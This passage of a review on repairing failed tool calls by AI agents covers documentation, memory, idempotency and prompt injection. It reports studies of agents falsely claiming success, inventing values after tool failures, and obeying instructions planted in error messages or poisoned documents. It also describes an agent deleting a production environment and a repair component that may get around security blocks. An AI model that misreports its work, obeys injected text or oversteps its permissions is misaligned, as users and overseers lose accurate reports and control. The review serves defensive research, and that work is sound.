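The agent receives the new documentation and examples before its first call. Fang and colleagues tested them on the part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard that runs real functions, and on StableToolBench, a set of 790 requests for web APIs.

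| Berkeley / StableToolBench | Original documentation | Rewritten documentation | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9 / 55.8 | 89.9 / 57.9 | 90.8 / 59.5 | 92.9 / 62.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.8 / 63.1 | 93.6 / 64.4 | 92.7 / 67.8 | 94.5 / 69.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.0 / 60.7 | 89.0 / 63.5 | 91.9 / 65.3 | 92.5 / 65.9 |

Rewriting the documentation added between 1.3 and 4.0 points. Examples helped more in five of the six comparisons, much as StackExchange posts helped more than manual pages for kubectl. Deleting about half of the parameter descriptions lowered GPT-3.5's score on the Berkeley test from 87.0% to 77.8%, and the full method restored it to 87.3%.

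The method suits tools that an agent can call freely. It doesn't work well if the arguments include long IDs or access tokens that come from other tools, and a developer would need a test environment for any tool that sends messages or deletes data.

### Lessons stored from earlier runs

An agent can also record what happened in past tasks and retrieve the relevant parts later. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) compared two forms of this memory on nine open models with 2 to 120 billion parameters. A tool graph records which tool followed which in successful runs and suggests which tool to call next. Insights are short written lessons about what to do or avoid in a situation, such as looking up a holiday's date before using it.

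H-EPM, the better of the two tool graphs, scored significantly higher than no memory in only 4 of 18 comparisons. On one of the two benchmarks, it used 2.7 times as many model calls. To find out where its gains came from, Hwang and colleagues varied the method on three models. The results for Mistral Small 3.2 were typical of the cases where the graph had helped.

| Mistral Small 3.2 on ToolSandbox | Score out of 100 |
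|---|---|
| No memory | 54.5 |
| Tool graph | 60.3 |
| Tool graph with its suggestions removed | 60.2 |
| No memory, with an instruction to try the tools before giving up | 59.4 |
| Insights | 62.0 |
| Insights and the instruction | 67.1 |
| Correct next tool suggested every time | 68.2 |

The graph's suggestions contributed almost nothing. The extra steps around them led the agent to make more tool calls, and one sentence in the prompt had nearly the same effect. Without these controls, the gain would have looked like evidence that the memory helped.

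Insights did better, with significant gains in 9 of the 18 comparisons, one significant loss, and almost no extra model calls. They added an average of 2.9 points on ToolSandbox and 4.7 on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks across the nine models. The two models that started with the highest scores on the Berkeley tasks did slightly worse with insights, but neither drop was significant. Lessons drawn only from successful runs worked about as well as lessons that also drew on failures, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent benefits specifically from remembering its mistakes.

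### Documents before and after a failure

None of these studies compared giving a model documents before its first call with giving it the same documents after a failure. The closest comparison is between index lookup and constant retrieval on CloudAPIBench. Their average results were almost equal, but one worked better for common APIs and the other for rare ones.

The effects are hard to compare because they are percentages of different totals. RTLFixer's 18.6-point gain is measured on programs that had already failed, while CypherGuard's 2.3-point gain is measured on all questions. If a fifth of an agent's first calls fail, repairing another 18.6% of those failures would raise its overall success rate by only 3.7 points, but documentation supplied in advance can change the result of any call.

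| Study | Tool | When the text arrives | Compared with | Effect (percentage points unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Cloud APIs | After a draft, before execution | No documents | GPT-4o: −15.0 with constant retrieval, +8.2 with selective retrieval |
| Liu and colleagues | Web APIs | After a failed request | Same loop without retrieval | GPT-3.5: +6.0 and +5.2 |
| *RTLFixer* | Verilog compiler | After a failed compilation | Same loop without retrieval | GPT-3.5: +18.6; GPT-4: +7 |
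| Qi and colleagues | Circuit-testing checker | After a failed check | Random example, equal attempts | More repairs with a similar example |
| Chen and Ozsoy | Graph database | After an empty result | Same loop without looking up values | GPT-5.4 mini: +2.3 |
| *Learning from Execution* | Unfamiliar Python libraries | Before the first attempt | No documentation | Limited gains; all models below 60% |
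| Fang and colleagues | Python functions and web APIs | Before the first call | Original documentation | +1.3 to +4.0 from rewriting alone |
| Hwang and colleagues | Simulated tools | Before each call | No memory | Insights: +2.9 and +4.7 on average |

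## Repairs that cause harm

A repair that merely fails wastes a model call and some time, but other repairs leave the user worse off than the error did. An agent may charge a customer twice, report a result that no tool returned, or follow an instruction that an attacker placed in an error message or a troubleshooting post.

### Repeated side effects

A call is idempotent if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment is not, because every repeat adds another comment.

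Payments are the standard example of the danger. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, describe an agent that renews a subscription:

1. The agent calls `process_renewal` with the amount 1200.
2. The payment service takes the money and sends a confirmation.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent receives a timeout error.
4. The agent or its harness sends the call again, as it would after any temporary fault.
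5. The service treats this as a new request and charges the account a second time.

Retrieval can't help here, because a manual can't show whether step 2 took place. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to the first attempt and reuses on every retry. The service stores the key, and when the same key arrives again, it returns the original result without charging again.

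UndoBench tests how often agents recover safely from such faults. It has 36 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and cloud services, and the researchers reserved 12 of them for testing. Each test is a pair of runs with the same random seed, one with a fault and one without. A program checks the final state and a log of every change, so it also catches changes that happened twice. An agent that can't do a task even without a fault reveals nothing about recovery, so the main measure leaves those pairs out:

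conditional recovery rate = (pairs in which both runs succeed) / (pairs in which the fault-free run succeeds)

In the main study, two small Llama models completed 2,406 of 2,880 fault-free runs (83.5%). When the confirmation of a change went missing, they succeeded in 1,124 of the matching runs, a conditional recovery rate of 46.7%. With a harness that resent failed calls, the rate was 42.8%, and 53.3% of all runs duplicated a change. These figures reflect the resending policy more than the models' judgement. Only three of the 12 services recognized keys, so attaching them to every call raised the rate only to 53.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

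Sah and colleagues then ran the same tests on two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models' conditional recovery rate was 21.5% with resending and 33.2% with keys that few services recognized. When they made all 12 services recognize the keys, the rate rose to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model returned an empty or invalid reply before calling any tool.

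The right protection also depends on when the fault strikes. On four workflows that make changes in several steps, the two commercial models had these conditional recovery rates:

| Time of the fault | Resend | Resend with keys | Check, then resend if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 77.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43.1% | 46.0% | 75.0% |

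Keys stop a single call from being repeated, but they can't complete or undo a half-finished series of changes. Checking first rescued only one of the four workflows from a partial change. In that workflow, the check found that the new version of a cloud service was already running, so the agent skipped the deployment and switched traffic to that version. In another, an interrupted Git operation had left a lock file that the harness had no way to remove.

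### When checking first is not enough

UndoBench mostly tests fixed recovery policies. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests what agents do when they can decide for themselves. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked with six simulated services in the LIMBO benchmark, which records every change that takes effect. Their instructions were to perform each action exactly once.

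When the confirmation of a change was lost, the six frontier models duplicated the change in only 0.5% of cases, because they checked whether it had gone through before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of cases. Without the "exactly once" instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% across six of the models on faults that a lookup could resolve, mostly because the weaker models became less careful.

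But when the original request was still on its way, the frontier models duplicated the change in 56% of cases. The rate was 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this. A request that times out may be lost or merely slow, and until a slow request takes effect, every check returns the same answer as if it had been lost. An agent that completes the task when the request is lost must resend it at some point. If a slow request is delayed long enough, the agent will resend that too, and both copies will take effect.

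Waiting works if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In LIMBO, when late requests arrived after 90 seconds, waiting 60 seconds before checking led to exactly one change in 43% of cases, and waiting 120 seconds did so in 99%. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour led to exactly one change in only 84% of cases, and a run took 50 minutes on average. With keys on every service and a harness that attached them, 94% of cases ended with exactly one change, and a run took a minute and a half.

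Models readily use idempotency keys. When every service accepted them, four models attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding `-retry1`. A harness can prevent both errors by assigning the key itself.

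Some safeguards led to more duplicate changes. When the harness retried calls automatically, without involving the model, the share of runs with exactly one change fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness had duplicated the change before the model could check. LangChain's retry middleware is unsuitable for calls that are unsafe to repeat for the same reason. In another test, GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would check before every retry. It then asked the human operator for help less often and relied on the check, which couldn't detect late requests. Its rate of duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

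Agents were sometimes safer with no way to check whether a change had gone through than with an unreliable one. Frontier models duplicated 13% of the changes they could not look up, compared with 28% to 31% of those they could, because they usually asked the operator when they had no way to check. LIMBO's operator was always truthful and could see what had happened, which a person on call may not be able to do.

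In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs duplicated a change, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. A user who read only the final message would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

### Invented results

An agent can also do harm without changing anything, by reporting a value that its tool did not return. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call the tool, and the tool never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if the model gave a value anyway or declined for a false reason, such as claiming that it had no access to account balances.

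With a typical system prompt, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. That average depends on the mix of failures in the test, because the rates for individual failures differ greatly.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Success, with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| Success, with a corrupted value such as `#Zx!!` | 23.3% |
| Success, with outdated information | 18.6% |
| Success, without the necessary field | 14.0% |
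| Success, with no data | 8.1% |
| Success, cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A server error or a timeout | 0.0% |

The model only had to pass on an explicit error, but it had to recognize a silent one from the content returned by a call marked as successful. It did worst when unusable text appeared where the answer should have been. Repeating that text counts the same as making up a number in these figures, although a user is much more likely to notice "the balance is [REDACTED]" than a plausible dollar amount.

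A higher pass rate can conceal harm because it counts every call that runs, including those that return the wrong result. Suppose 100 calls fail and one repair method corrects 40 of them. A second method corrects the same 40 but also changes 30 others so that they run and return the wrong result. Its pass rate is 70% instead of 40%, but the only difference is that it has turned 30 explicit errors into silent ones. Many of the kubectl repairs that Llama 3.1 8B made without documents ran but returned the wrong result. An agent that receives an empty list from such a command may wrongly tell the user that no pods are running.

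However, models don't always report explicit errors honestly. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request and a plainly visible tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program. People read all 3,600 responses. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of the responses falsely claimed success, which seems to contradict the zero in the table above.

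The wording of the requests probably explains the conflict. In the first three models tested, the rate of false claims was close to zero when the request was neutral, was urgent or implied that a particular answer was expected. False claims were common when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, and reached 85.0% when the request forced a choice. Forced choices made up a fifth of the tasks, so they account for 17 of the 28.5 percentage points in these models' average. The tasks also differed between conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. But it suggests that a harness that requires an answer, or a prompt that doesn't let the model report failure, can undo the benefit of a clear error message. In the forbidden-access test described earlier, some coding agents likewise left made-up result files.

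Both studies greatly reduced the problem by giving the model an explicit way to report failure. Sethi and colleagues required a line before each answer that gave the retrieval status as `OK` or `FAILED`, which cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. With only an instruction to verify the tool's output, the rate was 6.5%. A harness can parse the line and stop a `FAILED` value from reaching the next step. In the study of visible failures, the model had to fill in fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. False claims of success fell to 0.8%, compared with 9.3% under a general instruction to be transparent.

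Neither study included tools that worked, so the tests can't show whether these formats lead models to reject good results. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found none that specified what to do after a tool failure. They suggest converting silent failures into explicit errors before the model receives them, but did not test this.

### Instructions in errors and documents

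Error messages and retrieved posts enter the same prompt as the user's request. An attacker who can write part of a message or post can try to make the model treat it as an instruction, which is called indirect prompt injection. Repair seems a natural target because an agent that has just failed has to choose its next action.

In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) tested whether models obey planted instructions more readily in an error message than in an ordinary result. Across four models, compliance averaged 50% for the error message and 16.7% for ordinary results, but this comparison is based on very little data. Two models always complied with the original error message and two never did. One of the two that never did, Qwen3-Coder, obeyed the instructions in two-thirds of the ordinary results. When the researchers varied the error message, however, every model obeyed at least one version.

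The same text failed against two finished products, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, which flagged it as an attempt to steal data. Patel and Pai credit both the products' safeguards and the agents' access to another search tool, which let them carry on without the broken one. An agent with only one tool for the job might be easier to mislead.

Coding agents were also wary of error messages in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026). The study had agents set up software projects that contained various traps, using nine combinations of model and harness. When an error message recommended installing a suspicious package, the agents refused in all 90 runs. They found, for example, that the project's own files did not list the package.

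Documentation misled the agents far more effectively than error messages did. When a project's instructions pointed to an untrusted package source, the agents caught the problem in only 17 of 90 runs if the source was on the local machine and 30 of 90 if it was at an outside web address. In 270 runs, the agents never refused to install versions with known security flaws. Retrieved manuals and posts are more like these setup instructions than like error messages, because a developer has presented them to the model as reliable. Poisoned documents may therefore be the greater danger for retrieval-augmented repair, although none of these experiments searched for documents after a failure.

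An attacker may need little access to poison such a collection. *ImportSnare* (2025), which studies poisoned code manuals, assumes that the attacker can add documents but not change existing ones, and does not know the exact queries. Error messages could make the queries easier to guess, because many users of a tool receive the same text and the search key includes it.

Bad advice can do damage without an attacker. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a meeting at Amazon about outages of its shopping site. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that in that incident an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It blamed the extent of the disruption on its own systems, which had let one team's mistake spread too far. An internal wiki is the kind of source a company would give to a repair component.

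### Defences and their limits

Restricting the collection to trusted sources is the simplest defence. RAG-Repair's StackExchange questions, for example, came from a fixed dataset that an attacker can't add posts to. But the votes used to select them filtered for usefulness and don't establish that every command in a post is safe.

A service that collects documentation for agents can spread bad instructions to all its users. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that researchers found one such service, Context7, passing outsiders' instructions to coding agents without filtering them. SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks* describes a similar demonstration against another service, in which planted dependencies ended up in the agents' code.

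The harness can also try to treat documents as data, for example by labelling them as reference material and filtering out anything that looks like a command to the model. This is difficult in repair because troubleshooting posts are useful for the steps they recommend, and those steps can look like commands. Still, in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a filter for a security-monitoring agent raised the detection rate for planted instructions in logs from 25.0% to 94.5%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless text.

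False information can be as harmful as a planted command. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attackers who sent crafted requests that put misleading entries in a system's monitoring data, leading IT agents to compromise their own clusters. Cleaning the data according to its expected structure blocked these attacks without reducing normal performance. The same method could work on error messages with fixed fields, but forum posts lack that structure.

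Warnings in the prompt cover only the dangers they list. With the most detailed of Bagmar and Saraf's security prompts, three Codex models detected a hidden package source in 93% of runs, up from none, but still never objected to a version with known flaws. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check versions, it refused one such package in all 10 runs, up from 2 in 10. They report that a program that checks names, sources and versions before installation closes most of the gap without relying on the model to check.

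Choosing a more resistant model reduces the risk of injection but doesn't remove it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate is one success in 200 attempts, and an attacker can often try again. The competition also asked attackers to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer, so a user who reads only that answer may miss it.

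The harness can ask a person before running a repair that changes something. A repaired `kubectl get` can usually run without approval, but a repaired `kubectl delete` should wait for it. An outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 illustrates the risk of skipping this step. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company's coding agent, Kiro, decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error and called AI's involvement a coincidence. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* quotes an employee's account of at least two outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening.

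Human approval prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the problem. Claude Code normally shows a command to the user before running it. In that harness, Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local source in all 10 runs, compared with 9 of 30 in a harness that ran commands immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in only 3 of 10 Claude Code runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. When the model missed it, the user would have had to spot the problem in the command itself. People can miss such problems too, as in the incident with the outdated wiki, where a person followed the advice.

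The harness can instead limit which repairs are possible. In the security-monitoring system, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions, and ordinary software writes the command and checks each argument. A planted instruction can still lead the model to choose the wrong action, but not to invent a new command. However, the model also can't make a repair that the developer left off the list, which rules out many of the repairs RAG-Repair is meant to make.

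These defences assume that the user's own request is legitimate. Tsay and colleagues warn that their component could also help an agent with a malicious goal, for example by altering and repairing the failed calls of an agent that floods an online service with traffic to make it unavailable. RAG-Repair does not check whether a call should succeed, so if a security rule blocked the original call, the component may look for a version that gets past the rule. The harness therefore has to apply its permission checks to every repaired call and stop when a call is refused on security grounds.
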